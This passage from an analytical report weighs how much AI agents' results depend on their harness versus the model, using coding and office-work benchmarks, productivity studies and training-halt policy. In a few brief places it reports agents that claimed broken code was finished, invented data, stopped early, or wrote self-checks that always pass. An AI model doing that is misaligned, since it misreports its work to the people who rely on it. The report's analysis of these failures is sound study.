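Nebius's fine-tuned model scored 29 points lower in mini-SWE-agent than in OpenHands. The original model also scored 11 points lower in mini-SWE-agent, so training explains about 18 points of the drop. The fine-tuned model beat the original in every harness, but training added 24 points in OpenHands and only 6 in mini-SWE-agent. Thangarajah's team took three of the four OpenHands scores from earlier reports, so differences in test conditions may account for some of the gap.

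SWE-Lego's model lost even more in OpenCode, 44 points. It requested tools in a format that OpenCode could not read, so most of its runs contained no usable action. That loss is weak evidence about the model's ability to fix bugs, and an adapter that translated the requests might recover many of the lost points.

Thangarajah's team then fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B on 576 successful sessions they had recorded of another model, GLM-4.7, working in Claude Code. The fine-tuned model's pass rate rose by 10.0 points in Claude Code, 3.8 in mini-SWE-agent and 1.6 in OpenCode. If a vendor shipped a model trained this way as a routine update, its customers would see a large gain in the vendor's own harness and little elsewhere. That would look like an improvement to the harness, even though only the weights had changed.

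### Gains that pass rates miss

Benchmarks run agents without a user present, so they don't measure much of what people notice when using one. A product could improve a lot for its users while its pass rate stayed flat. The evidence for such gains is uneven.

The tests of Codex CLI and of GitHub's semantic search both found gains in speed, which is fairly easy to measure. But faster work isn't always an improvement. Anthropic shortened waits by cutting reasoning effort, then reversed the change after five weeks because users disliked the results.

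In tests over time, both Qwen Code and Claude Code became more expensive to run with a fixed model, though individual updates can still save money. One release of Qwen Code fixed a fault in how it shortened the conversation, and token use fell by about a quarter with little change in the pass rate. Much of that saving came from undoing problems introduced earlier.

Permission settings determine which commands an agent may run without asking. Good settings could spare a developer dozens of interruptions a day or stop an agent from deleting the wrong folder. Ben Sghaier and colleagues found that changes to Qwen Code's security components, such as the sandbox that isolates the agent's commands, generally did not lower its measured quality, which suggests that vendors can work on safety without lowering the pass rate. However, they did not count interruptions or prevented accidents, the benefits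 users would care about.

Parallel work may be the most valuable of these gains. The OpenAI team gave each change its own copy of the product, so several agents could work at once, and some runs lasted more than six hours while the engineers slept. An engineer who can supervise five agents will get more done than one who supervises one, even if the pass rate is the same. The team merged an average of 3.5 changes per engineer per day, but that figure comes from one team at the company that sells Codex, and there is no comparison figure.

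As output grew, people's capacity to review it became the team's main bottleneck. Codex now records one video of a bug and another of the fix, and engineers can approve most of the automatic clean-up changes in under a minute. Lopopolo doesn't report how many faults got through, so it is unclear whether review became easier or only quicker.

### Why revenue and user numbers are weak evidence

Coding agents are popular. Ben Sghaier and colleagues cite a count of more than 456,000 sets of changes that five agents submitted to public projects in six months. OpenCode gained about 107,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) within ten months of its launch. But OpenCode works with many companies' models, so new models make it more useful even if its own code doesn't improve.

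Prices and usage limits also change. Anthropic reset usage limits for all Claude Code subscribers on 23 April, after complaints about quality. The reset probably increased use for a while without improving the product.

Revenue is even harder to interpret, because many customers pay by the token. If a new release uses 70% more tokens to fix the same bug, those customers pay more and the vendor's revenue goes up.

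## How much unused value does a fixed model hold?

Product histories can't show how much better a fixed model could still get, because vendors keep changing the model and the harness together. Researchers can instead estimate the gap between what a model achieves in the harness people use now and what it could achieve in a better one. They have three ways to do this, and all three can give misleading results.

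### Three measures of unused capability

The simplest measure of unused value is the score in the best known harness minus the score in the default one. For GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the gap was 2.5 points. This measure is too low if a better harness is possible but nobody has built it. It can also be too high, because the top score among many harnesses is partly luck and a low default score widens the gap. For example, Claude Code's low score with Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench 2.0 rose by 12 points on the repaired version of the benchmark.

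The second measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes, minus the pass rate of a single attempt. For GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench, this gap is 9 points with five attempts per task. Choosing among those attempts can add at most 9 points, and only a perfect verifier would gain all 9. A better harness could add more, because a new tool might let the model solve tasks it failed in all five attempts.

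This kind of gap can widen because an agent gets worse. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, gave agents 24 hours on each of 14 machine-learning competition tasks. They compared the submission that scored best in the agents' own tests with the one that scored best in the hidden test. The table gives the average percentage of human entries that each beat.

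| Setup | Submission the agents would choose | Best submission | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 66.5 | 69.3 | 2.8 |
| Three separate agents | 67.8 | 71.8 | 4.0 |
| Three agents that could message each other | 58.9 | 68.6 | 9.7 |

The agents that could message each other had the largest gap because they were much worse than a single agent at picking out their best submissions. Those submissions were no better than the single agent's best.

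The third measure converts a gain into the amount of extra training that would have produced it. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, call this the compute-equivalent gain and define it in four steps:

1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with an amount of computation C.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new performance p*.
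3. Estimate the training computation C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the enhancement.
4. Divide C′ by C.

A result of 5 means that the enhancement helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the computation. Davidson and colleagues applied this measure to results that other researchers had published by 2023. Most enhancements scored above 5, and some scored above 20. However, many of the enhancements included fine-tuning, so their gains didn't come from a fixed model. The next table shows the main enhancements that didn't change the weights.

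| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the instructions | Over 26 on one language benchmark, lower on others | 5 to 50 |
| Chain of thought (asking for step-by-step reasoning) | Over 9 on many benchmarks | 10 |
| LATS, a harness that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 |
| Tree of thoughts, which searches through lines of reasoning | Too little data | 100 |

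The LATS figure comes from GPT-3.5, which ran in LATS and beat GPT-4 on the programming problems when GPT-4 had only a few examples to follow. Davidson's team estimated that training GPT-4 took ten times as much computation as training GPT-3.5. LATS avoided that extra training but cost about 80 times as much to run per problem.

These figures describe models from 2020 to 2023, and developers have since built some of the gains into newer models, for example by training them to reason step by step without being asked. Davidson's team already found smaller gains from chain of thought when they checked somewhat newer models.

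The measure also has two general weaknesses. An enhancement may help with only one kind of task, whereas more training tends to help with most. And the calculation fails when the model can't do the task at all without the enhancement, which is why Davidson and colleagues give no figure for many agents.

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) puts the gain from the first reasoning models at roughly tenfold, with results for Claude ranging from 1 to 100. These models had extra training, so most of this isn't a fixed-model gain either. But for Claude, Epoch AI attributes about half of the gain to longer thinking, which needs no change to the weights once a model has learned to reason. If that means half on a multiplicative scale, longer thinking was equivalent to about a threefold increase in training, but it required 10 to 20 times as much output.

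For scale, Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* estimates that multiplying effective compute by ten raises performance by about one human standard deviation, enough to move a median exam candidate to about the 84th percentile. The estimate has large error bars, and effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation.

Nobody seems to have estimated a compute-equivalent gain for a modern coding harness. The data would be hard to get. Epoch AI lacked enough information to make even its rough estimate for Gemini, Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok models.

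### Splitting an improvement between model and harness

When a product's model and harness both change, how much of the gain you attribute to each can depend on which change you count first. Liu and Han's published scores show this. The table gives pass rates on their larger set of SWE-bench Verified tasks, averaging the two runs of the older model in mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
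|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (older) | 66.6% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B (newer) | 70.1% | 79.3% |

Suppose a company moves from the older model in OpenCode to the newer model in mini-SWE-agent, and its pass rate rises by 12.7 points. If it changes the harness first, the harness adds 4.3 points and the model then adds 8.4. If it changes the model first, the model adds 3.5 points and the harness then adds 9.2. The harness therefore accounts for about a third of the same gain in one order and almost three quarters in the other.

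The difference comes from an interaction, which is the part of the gain that appears only when both changes happen:

interaction = total gain − gain from the harness alone − gain from the model alone

= 12.7 − 4.3 − 3.5 = 4.9 points

Some of this interaction comes from OpenCode's reply limit, which mostly hurt the newer model, and some of it may be chance.

The interaction between model and harness can be larger than the whole improvement. On Liu and Han's 45 hard tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 22 in mini-SWE-agent. Switching only the harness, to OpenCode, lowered the count to 19, and switching only the model, to DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, lowered it to an average of 20.5. Making both changes raised it to 27, 5 more than the original setup. The samples are small, so the exact numbers mean little, but the example shows why a single percentage for "the harness's contribution" can be meaningless.

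A common compromise is to average the credit over both orders, which gives the harness about 6.8 of the 12.7 points in the Qwen example. This is a reasonable way to share credit, but it doesn't predict what either change would do alone, so publishing all four scores is more useful.

Studies that compare many models and harnesses also disagree about how much each contributes. *How good is your harness?* fits a statistical model to Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores and concludes that picking the best harness gains about as much as picking the best model. Liu and Han cite a different benchmark, Agents' Last Exam, where scores vary by 4.9 points across five harnesses with the model fixed and by 16.8 points across twelve models with the harness fixed. Both results depend on which models and harnesses the researchers included. Adding one very bad harness would make harnesses look more important, and the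 range of scores across twelve models will usually be wider than the range across five.

### From points to finished software

A higher pass rate is valuable to a company only if it helps produce software that works and that people use. Writing the code is just one step towards that.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how much of the extra code reaches that stage. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, with records of when each first used an AI tool. They matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier, when fewer people had access to such tools, and compared how the two developers' activity changed. The table shows the estimated effect of adopting autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone.

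| Measure of activity | Multiple of the level without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (proposals to merge changes) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new apps in four app marketplaces had grown, but the total use of new apps in their first three months had not.

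Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one stage and the human effort in the next. This number describes how easily one can replace the other, and anything well below 1 means that they mostly need each other. In a simplified version with one stage, where code X and human effort H count equally, output Y is:

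Y = (½X⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X and H both start at 1, output Y does too. Raising X to 2.8 while H stays at 1 raises output by 24%, and even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. Once X reaches 2.8, a harness that helps the model write more code would therefore add almost nothing, while one that makes review easier could add a lot.

The study compares developers with and without AI tools, and both the tools and the models changed over the period, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. It also omits internal company software and measures quality only indirectly. But it is strong evidence that gains in coding activity can greatly exceed gains in finished software.

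He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied a software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers had records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. They compared the change in each developer's output after the developer started using AI with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same.

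Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3, a factor of 2.09. In the main estimate by He and colleagues, AI accounts for a smaller increase, a factor of 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average increases of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual threshold. The researchers think those methods understate an effect that grows over time. The size of the effect is therefore quite uncertain, but some increase is likely.

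Much of the gain seems to have come slowly. Output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI, then kept rising with further use. If the later rise reflects learning, a fixed model would still hold unused value, since people could keep learning to use it. But three strong new models came out during the same months. When the team added an imaginary release in August 2025 to their analysis, its estimated effect was as large as those of the real releases, so they could not separate learning from better models.

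The extra work also roughly doubled the number of pull requests each reviewer had to handle, and the share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, which is somewhat reassuring, but that measure would miss many defects. Spending on Claude Code per pull request rose more than tenfold in nine months.

### The same pass rate for less money

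A cheaper harness can create value without solving a single additional benchmark task. The expected value of giving an agent a task is roughly:

net value = p × v − c − r

Here p is the pass rate, v is the value of a correct result, c is the cost of running the agent and r is the cost of reviewing its work.

Suppose the online shop has hundreds of small display errors, each worth $3 to fix. The agent fixes 60% of them, and checking an attempt costs $1 of someone's time. If each run costs $2, the shop loses an average of $1.20 per attempt and should leave the errors alone. If a better harness cuts the cost of a run to 50 cents without changing the pass rate, the shop gains an average of 30 cents per attempt, and the hundreds of errors become worth fixing.

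Liu and Han's figures imply that a developer using GLM-5.3-Flash could cut costs by about 70% by switching from Claude Code to OpenCode, with no clear loss in pass rate.

Cheaper runs matter less where review is the main expense. If checking each attempt cost $10, the shop would lose money with either harness. For a security flaw worth thousands of dollars, the shop should pay for the harness most likely to succeed. At the company He and colleagues studied, Claude Code cost $856 per developer per month by April 2026, so a harness that did the same work with half the tokens would have saved about $430 of that.

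### The case for a large unused stock

People who work on harnesses often argue that current models can do far more than users see. Osmani's practitioner's guide, *Agent Harness Engineering*, bases this argument on everyday failures. An agent breaks a project's convention because nobody told it about it, or reports that broken code is finished because nothing made it run a check. Each failure has a visible cause and a specific fix, so a team that keeps fixing them should keep getting better results from the same model.

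This is the strongest argument for a large stock of unused value, and it fits OpenAI's account of how its engineers got more out of Codex by giving it missing tools and information. Benchmarks built from public projects would miss much of this value, because the information an agent lacks is often specific to one company. But Osmani's benchmark evidence is weaker, because LangChain's gain and the gap between Claude Code and other harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0 both have the problems already described.

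Davidson and colleagues give a second reason to expect more gains. Researchers have often combined enhancements or improved on earlier ones, and some enhancements only start to work once a model is capable enough. Harness designs that failed with earlier models, and that nobody has tried since, could therefore work with each new model.

There is also a theoretical argument that training can't make harnesses redundant. These models pass text through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much step-by-step work they can do before producing each token. A harness can call the model many times and save results between calls. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) concludes that training can't fully move what a harness does into the weights of a model of the same size. This is a good argument for running the model in a loop, but it doesn't show that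 a more elaborate harness would do better than mini-SWE-agent, which already has a loop.

### The case that new models absorb harness gains

The opposing view is that most progress comes from new models, and each new generation soon does by itself what engineers had built into the harness. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page summarises a 2025 article by Ho and Denain that predicts this for multi-agent systems. Many of these systems rely on elaborate prompts, and Ho and Denain expected developers to train models to cooperate instead.

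Brilliantov and colleagues provide the best evidence for this view. Many harnesses for machine-learning work control when the model explores a new idea and when it refines an old one. The team added such features one at a time, mostly with the open-weight model GLM 5.2, and kept the hardware and time budget the same. By far the largest gain came from letting the model read files and run code itself. After that, neither the choice of search method nor adding more agents made a significant difference.

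Their simplest design, called Malena, is one long session with a few tools. They compared it with four published harnesses, using the same models, on 30 competition tasks and 40 research tasks. None of the four beat it with any frontier model. One was slightly ahead with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, but that could be chance. The records of the runs suggest that the four harnesses had no clear advantage because the agent switched between new ideas and refinements without instructions from a harness.

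Malena is the researchers' own design, and the margins of error are wide enough to allow gains of several points. Malena also runs on OpenCode, so it is itself a competent harness. The result supports the view that adding machinery to a good, simple harness helps little. It is weaker evidence that training made the machinery redundant, since testing that would take several generations of similar models.

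An analysis from November 2026 points in the same direction. Ramp, a financial software company, tested models in their native harnesses and in a generic one with only a shell. Ramp built the benchmark from its own code, according to InstaLILY, another software company. *Smart models probably don't need their own harness* (micjm, 2026) compared the change in each model's score with its rating on an index of general ability. The table shows the three largest and three smallest losses among the 13 models.

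| Model | Ability index | Native harness | Generic harness | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 62 | 73.4% | 73.0% | −0.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 52 | 67.8% | 71.2% | +3.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 42 | 70.4% | 60.6% | −9.8 |
| Muse Wonder | 41 | 58.6% | 57.8% | −0.8 |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 | 64.4% | 55.4% | −9.0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 21 | 52.4% | 42.6% | −9.8 |

Stronger models tended to lose less, but the pattern is weak. Ability accounts for about 30% of the variation in how much models lost, and chance alone would produce a relationship this strong about 5% of the time. GPT-6.1 Terra and Muse Wonder have almost the same rating, yet one lost 9.8 points and the other 0.8.

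The developer may matter more than the model's strength. The two strongest models in the table are both Anthropic's, while two of the three largest losses are OpenAI's, and OpenAI trains its Codex models for its own harness. In *PostTrainBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can train small language models, Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model that did as well outside its native harness, scoring 17.1% in Claude Code and 17.3% in OpenCode. This could be because strong models don't need their own harness or because Claude models adapt well to others.

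Even a clear pattern would show only that strong models' current native harnesses add little to a plain shell. The models could still have much unused value, because both the native harnesses and the plain shell could be far from the best possible harness.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. On short tasks with clear tests, the evidence favors the second, since good simple harnesses do about as well as elaborate ones. The first is more plausible for long projects inside a company, where an agent often lacks information or permission that training can't supply, but controlled evidence is scarcest for those projects.

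### What this means for limits on training

If a fixed model holds a lot of unused value, companies could keep improving their products during a halt in training new models. A halt would then give up fewer benefits, but dangerous capabilities could also keep growing. If the model holds little unused value, a halt would keep capabilities nearly constant but give up most of the benefits that new models would have brought. Someone who wants a halt for safety reasons therefore can't claim both that little would be lost because harnesses will keep improving and that capabilities would stop growing.

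Davidson and colleagues emphasise the risk that many more groups could improve an existing model than could train a new one. They put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, while enhancing a model often costs less than 1% of its original training. A rule aimed at a few large developers would therefore miss most of the groups that could enhance a model. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, in which protective measures start below the level of capability considered dangerous, to leave room for later enhancements.

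The results from Brilliantov's team suggest that the strongest models may not need a large buffer to account for better harnesses alone. But the team tested hand-made harnesses on tasks with a clear score, and Davidson's enhancements also include fine-tuning. A policy that stops only large training runs would still let developers change the weights by fine-tuning.

A cap on the size of training runs would allow still more progress. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates that the computation needed to reach a given capability level halves about every two months. The figure is rough because MIRI, a research institute that favors strict limits on AI development, subjectively weighted different capability levels to get it. At that rate, a tenfold gain like the one from early reasoning models would equal about seven months of ordinary progress in training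 methods. Under a cap, those methods would probably matter far more than harness work.

If new models stopped arriving entirely, the absorption argument would be much weaker. Harness gains become redundant when a new model no longer needs them, so without new models each improvement would keep its value and later ones could build on it. Companies could also keep working on human bottlenecks, for instance by reorganising how they review code. Demirer and colleagues describe these bottlenecks, and their results suggest that such adjustments take many months even when a company pays for unlimited use.

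No frontier model has stayed the best available for years while engineers kept improving harnesses for it, so nobody has observed a long halt in model progress. A better model usually arrives within months, and engineers shift their harness work to it. The longest controlled comparisons cover about six months of Qwen Code releases and two versions of Claude Code a year apart. In both cases, the developers could design for newer models than the one tested.

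These records could understate the gains a halt would produce, since companies could move money and engineers from training to harnesses. They could also overstate them, because the easiest improvements usually come first and good harnesses already have many of them. A partial test would be to pay a strong team to spend a year building harnesses for an open-weight model from 2024. The team would have to work without help from newer models, as it would during a halt.

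## Does the evidence from software carry over to other occupations?

Nearly all the evidence comes from fixing bugs and other work that an agent can do at a command line. Other occupations may gain less from better harnesses, because coding harnesses rely on features of software that much other work lacks. Several teams have tested this by running one model in several harnesses on office, finance and other professional tasks, and most found gaps of 5 to 10 points between harnesses. These gaps are larger than those in the best-controlled tests on bug fixes, but few of the newer tests include a rerun.

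### What software has that other work lacks

Six features of software make it easier to improve an agent through its harness.

- The work is already text. Code, error messages and bug reports are files that a harness can search, shorten and edit. Retrieval and context management depend on this.
- Tests are cheap and automatic. A harness needs them to catch a wrong fix or to choose among several attempts. An automated search for better harnesses may need to score thousands of runs.
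- Changes are reversible. Developers can restore the old code in seconds, so a harness can let an agent work for hours without asking permission.
- Safe copies are easy to make. Parallel attempts depend on this, because each one needs its own copy of the project.
- Public examples are plentiful. Models learn from them how to use standard tools, which is why a harness can offer little more than a shell. They also give developers tasks on which to tune a harness.
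- Users can build their own tools. A programmer whose agent keeps making the same mistake can add a check that afternoon, as OpenAI's engineers did for five months.

The next table compares fixing the online shop's bug with two other invented tasks. In one, an accountant prepares the shop's sales-tax return. In the other, a nurse visits a patient at home to change a wound dressing.

| Feature | Discount bug | Sales-tax return | Home visit |
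|---|---|---|---|
| Work in text | Yes | Mostly, but some facts are only in people's heads | Only the notes |
| Automatic tests | The project's test suite | For totals, but not for every judgment about what is taxable | None for how well the wound heals |
| Reversible changes | Yes | Yes until filing, after which mistakes can bring penalties | Often not |
| Safe copies | Yes | Yes, a copy of the accounts | No |
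| Public examples | Very many | Many published rules, few companies' accounts | Training material, few records of real visits |
| Users who build tools | Most | Some, mainly in spreadsheets | Few |

An agent could do much of the tax return in an ordinary coding harness by searching the sales records, writing a script to add them up, and comparing the total with the bank statements. But if the shop sells gift vouchers, the agent has to decide whether tax is due when a customer buys a voucher or when someone spends it. The totals can agree under either treatment, and a mistake might go unnoticed until an audit years later. Running the agent five times would produce more answers, but the harness would still have no way to identify the right one.

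A better harness could improve a home-visit nurse's notes or plan the route between patients, but it could do almost nothing for the visit itself.

### Agents' Last Exam

Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) built Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of professional work in 55 subfields, from law and finance to manufacturing and animation. More than 250 practitioners helped develop it, mostly by submitting projects they had already completed. The benchmark has 1,490 tasks, of which about 150 are public.

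In one group of tasks, the agent writes instructions for a machine that cuts a part out of metal. If a simulation shows the cutting tool colliding with something, the score is zero. Otherwise, the score depends on how closely the finished surface matches an expert's version. Code calculates this score, as it does for 93% of the public task types. A language model judges the rest, most of which involve images or video.

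These checks make the benchmark's scores more reliable, but they don't give the agent a verifier. The agent can't see the expert's version, just as it can't see the hidden tests on SWE-bench. A coding agent can still run the project's existing tests, but an accountant's or animator's files rarely come with tests.

Codex with GPT-5.5 scores 82% on Terminal-Bench. On Agents' Last Exam, it fully passes 38.1% of the easiest group of tasks, 22.7% of a group that covers every subfield, and none of the hardest group. With partial credit, its average score on the easiest group is 64.7%, so it often completes much of a task even when it fails.

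The figures that Liu and Han cite from this benchmark match its results table. With GPT-5.5, pass rates on the public tasks range from 19.1% to 24.0% across five harnesses, a spread of 4.9 points, or about seven tasks. With the open-source harness OpenClaw, pass rates range from 4.3% for Grok 4.3 to 21.1% for GPT-5.5, a spread of 16.8 points. The paper's text gives the number of models in that comparison as 12, but the table lists 14.

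Sun and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. That ratio depends heavily on the weak models in the comparison. The five best models in OpenClaw are only 7 points apart, about the same as the 7.2-point spread for Claude Opus 4.7 across three harnesses.

The comparison also leaves out GPT-5.4, which passed 20.5% of the tasks in OpenClaw and 7.2% in Codex, its native harness. That 13-point gap is nearly as large as the spread across all 14 models. GPT-5.5 did well in Codex, so something may have gone wrong in GPT-5.4's runs there, but the published scores aren't enough to confirm this.

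As with coding, a simple harness did about as well as a full product. The team wrote ALE-Claw, a reduced version of OpenClaw with a system prompt about 65% shorter. With GPT-5.5, it passed 23.0% of the tasks, one percentage point less than Codex, and its runs took 52 hours in total compared with 390.

A high rank on a coding leaderboard didn't carry over either. ForgeCode led Claude Code by 24 points on the March leaderboard for Terminal-Bench 2.0. On the 105 tasks of Agents' Last Exam that run on Linux, where both used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code led 16.7% to 13.3%. Claude Code was set up there to control a desktop as well as a command line, which may have helped it.

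The reasons agents fail suggest how much a better harness could help. Sun and colleagues used language models to classify the failures of Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, excluding runs that hit a time or resource limit.

| Cause of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong strategy | 30% |
| Missing professional knowledge | 25% |
| Stopping early or leaving out part of the work | 17% |
| Output in the wrong format or place | 10% |
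| Errors in code or calculation | 8% |
| Invented data | 6% |
| Trouble operating a graphical program | 4% |

Harness changes have already reduced early stopping in coding agents, and a simple check could catch many files in the wrong format. Early stopping and wrong file formats together account for 27% of the failures. Guidance could supply some of the missing knowledge if an expert took the time to write it. A wrong strategy is harder to fix without changing the model.

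Agents also avoided the software that professionals use. A graphical program is the main tool in 34% of the public tasks, but the agents mostly wrote scripts instead, even though the harness gave them a mouse, a keyboard and screenshots. Adding a tool doesn't help if the model keeps using methods from coding.

### Swapping harnesses on office work

*OfficePrism* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2027) tested harnesses on 420 requests to the departments of an invented company with 75 employees. A typical request is to find the head of the design department, look up that person's main email account and turn on an out-of-office message. The agent uses tools that read and change the company's database. To pass, it has to leave the database in the right state and give a response that a language model judges acceptable.

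Ten models each ran in five harnesses, with two ways of presenting the tools. That makes 20 comparisons in which only the harness changes. The median gap between the best and worst harness is 8.6 points, and the gaps range from 3.5 to 15.4.

Each combination ran only once, so some of each gap is due to chance. If reruns change the result on about 13% of tasks, as in Liu and Han's coding tests, the scores of five identical harnesses would differ by about 3 points from best to worst by chance alone. The typical gap is nearly three times that, so most of it probably reflects real differences between the harnesses.

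The simplest design was among the best. ReAct, a basic loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and tool calls, had a median pass rate of 70% to 71% across models. Claude Code's was 69% to 72% and OpenClaw's was 62% to 64%. A company that already uses one of the better harnesses would therefore gain much less than 8.6 points by switching.

*Harness-Bench*, whose small multimodal test produced some extreme reversals, also has a much larger set of 274 general tasks, including business operations, data work and software engineering. The next table gives average scores, with partial credit, for four of the ten models.

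| Harness | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 | Kimi-K3 | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 71.0 | 70.3 | 69.5 | 65.1 |
| OpenClaw | 73.1 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 58.3 |
| Hermes | 71.2 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 61.8 |
| Claude Code | 71.6 | 68.7 | 60.0 | 61.7 |
| Codex | 69.8 | 68.6 | 65.1 | 62.4 |
| Goose | 71.5 | 68.0 | 67.0 | 25.9 |
| Nanobot | 66.5 | 61.8 | 65.2 | 34.3 |

For nine of the ten models, the best and worst harnesses are 5.0 to 9.5 points apart. For Qwen3.8-27B the gap is 39.2 points, partly because of a problem also seen in coding. Goose has no separate tool for reading text files, but Qwen3.8-27B kept trying to call one, while other models read the files through Goose's shell. In some runs, Qwen3.8-27B also worked out what to do but never wrote its decisions to files.

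OpenAI's own harness, Codex, gave the company's models no advantage on these tasks. It ranked fifth or sixth of the seven harnesses with each of the three GPT-5.6 models. Any benefit these models get from training in Codex may therefore be specific to coding.

*Harness-Bench* also measured how much a user could gain by matching the harness to the model. The team chose the best harness for each model on one set of tasks and tested those choices on others. This raised the share of tasks completed in full by 2.5 to 2.7 points compared with using one good harness for every model, but left the average score almost unchanged. This comparison is a better guide to the practical gain than the gap between the best and worst harness, because a lucky top score can inflate that gap and most users don't start with the worst harness.

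*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on document work from 35 occupations, such as checking a news story against public records. The tasks were built around duties that workers said they would like to hand over to AI. GPT-5.4 scored 38.9 in Codex, 34.6 in OpenCode and 33.1 in OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 36.9 in Claude Code and 30.6 in OpenClaw, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same in both.

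The native harness usually leads in these results, unlike in *Harness-Bench*. Moving from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 in Claude Code added 9.2 points, more than any of the harness gaps above. The scores therefore don't support Li and colleagues' conclusion that the harness matters as much as the model.

Besides repository repair, Liu and Han ran some tests on spreadsheets and data analysis. On spreadsheets, harnesses differed by at most 2 points, which is a reason not to treat gaps of 5 to 10 points as normal for all office work. Those wider gaps probably come partly from comparing five or seven harnesses at once.

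### Correct numbers in a poor spreadsheet

In *Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) had agents build 101 financial models from scratch. Their benchmark, MBABench-2.0, grades the numbers with fixed checks and uses an AI judge for most of its 129 quality criteria, which include whether a reader can trace the formulas and whether changing one date updates the whole model. A spreadsheet passes only if every number is right and it has only a few violations of the other criteria.

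The best agent, GPT-6 Astra in Codex, passed 16% of the tasks. Pass rates differed greatly between Codex and ChatGPT for the same model, and between Claude Code and Anthropic's Excel add-in for Claude Fable 5.1. But the accuracy of the numbers stayed largely the same across the commercial harnesses. This fits the small differences Liu and Han found on spreadsheets, if their tests mainly graded cell values.

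The harness may therefore affect the quality of professional work in ways that a test of the final answer would miss. For instance, the Excel add-ins produced spreadsheets that were harder to audit than those the same models made in the vendors' own apps, more often leaving out names for important inputs, sources for assumptions and notes on formulas. Each agent attempted each task once, and 16% is only about 16 tasks, so the exact ranking is uncertain. Vendors don't reveal how their products work, so Poeltl and colleagues don't try to measure how much of each result comes from the harness.

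A system can answer every question in a task correctly and still fail on these criteria. One task required a financial model of a company for each of 3,653 days, followed by a valuation and 130 questions. Only Fable 5.1 in Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, answered all 130 correctly. It still failed the task, partly because it had hard-coded the dates and the ten-year horizon. An analyst who needed to start the forecast a month later would have had to edit the financial model by hand.

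Most wrong numbers came from causes that a harness can't easily detect. Agents misread the instructions in 44% of these cases and lacked professional judgment in 28%. One agent, for example, paid staff their full monthly salary twice a month. Misreading and poor judgment accounted for 85% of failures for the Claude and GPT agents, compared with 52% for the weaker agents. Errors in building or delivering the spreadsheet accounted for 13% and 47%, respectively. As in coding, stronger models leave fewer mechanical failures for a harness to fix.

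Agents could build their own checks into a spreadsheet, but the checks were often useless. In one case, GPT-6 Astra forecast each figure as the average of the past five years, then checked that the forecast lay between the lowest and highest values from those years, which is true of any average. Coding agents have the same problem with tests they write themselves.

### Two much larger gains

A specialised harness can make a large difference when a task has a clear structure and the answer can be checked against a source. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026) had agents turn clinical trial plans, which are PDFs with a median length of 122 pages, into structured data. The agents had to extract facts such as who can join the trial and which tests each patient has on which day.

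Finding the right pages was not the main difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 opened 96% of the pages it needed for the schedules of tests and visits but scored only 54.7% for reproducing which test belongs to which visit, so better retrieval would have helped it very little. GPT-6 Astra opened 85% of the pages and scored 86.8%.

Lin and colleagues then built TrialScribe, a harness with written guidance for each task and a loop that checks the output. It raised the scores of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B by 6.2 to 59.4 points on eight measures. With TrialScribe, the model matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex. The team developed the harness on different documents from those in the test, so memorised answers don't explain the gain.

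This is the best evidence here that harness work can help outside software. But the model started far behind, scoring only 32.5% on the test schedules in an ordinary harness, and the benchmark doesn't show how much a frontier model would gain from TrialScribe. The task is also easier to verify than most professional work, because each extracted fact should match something in the document. A lawyer deciding whether to settle a case has no such document to check the decision against.

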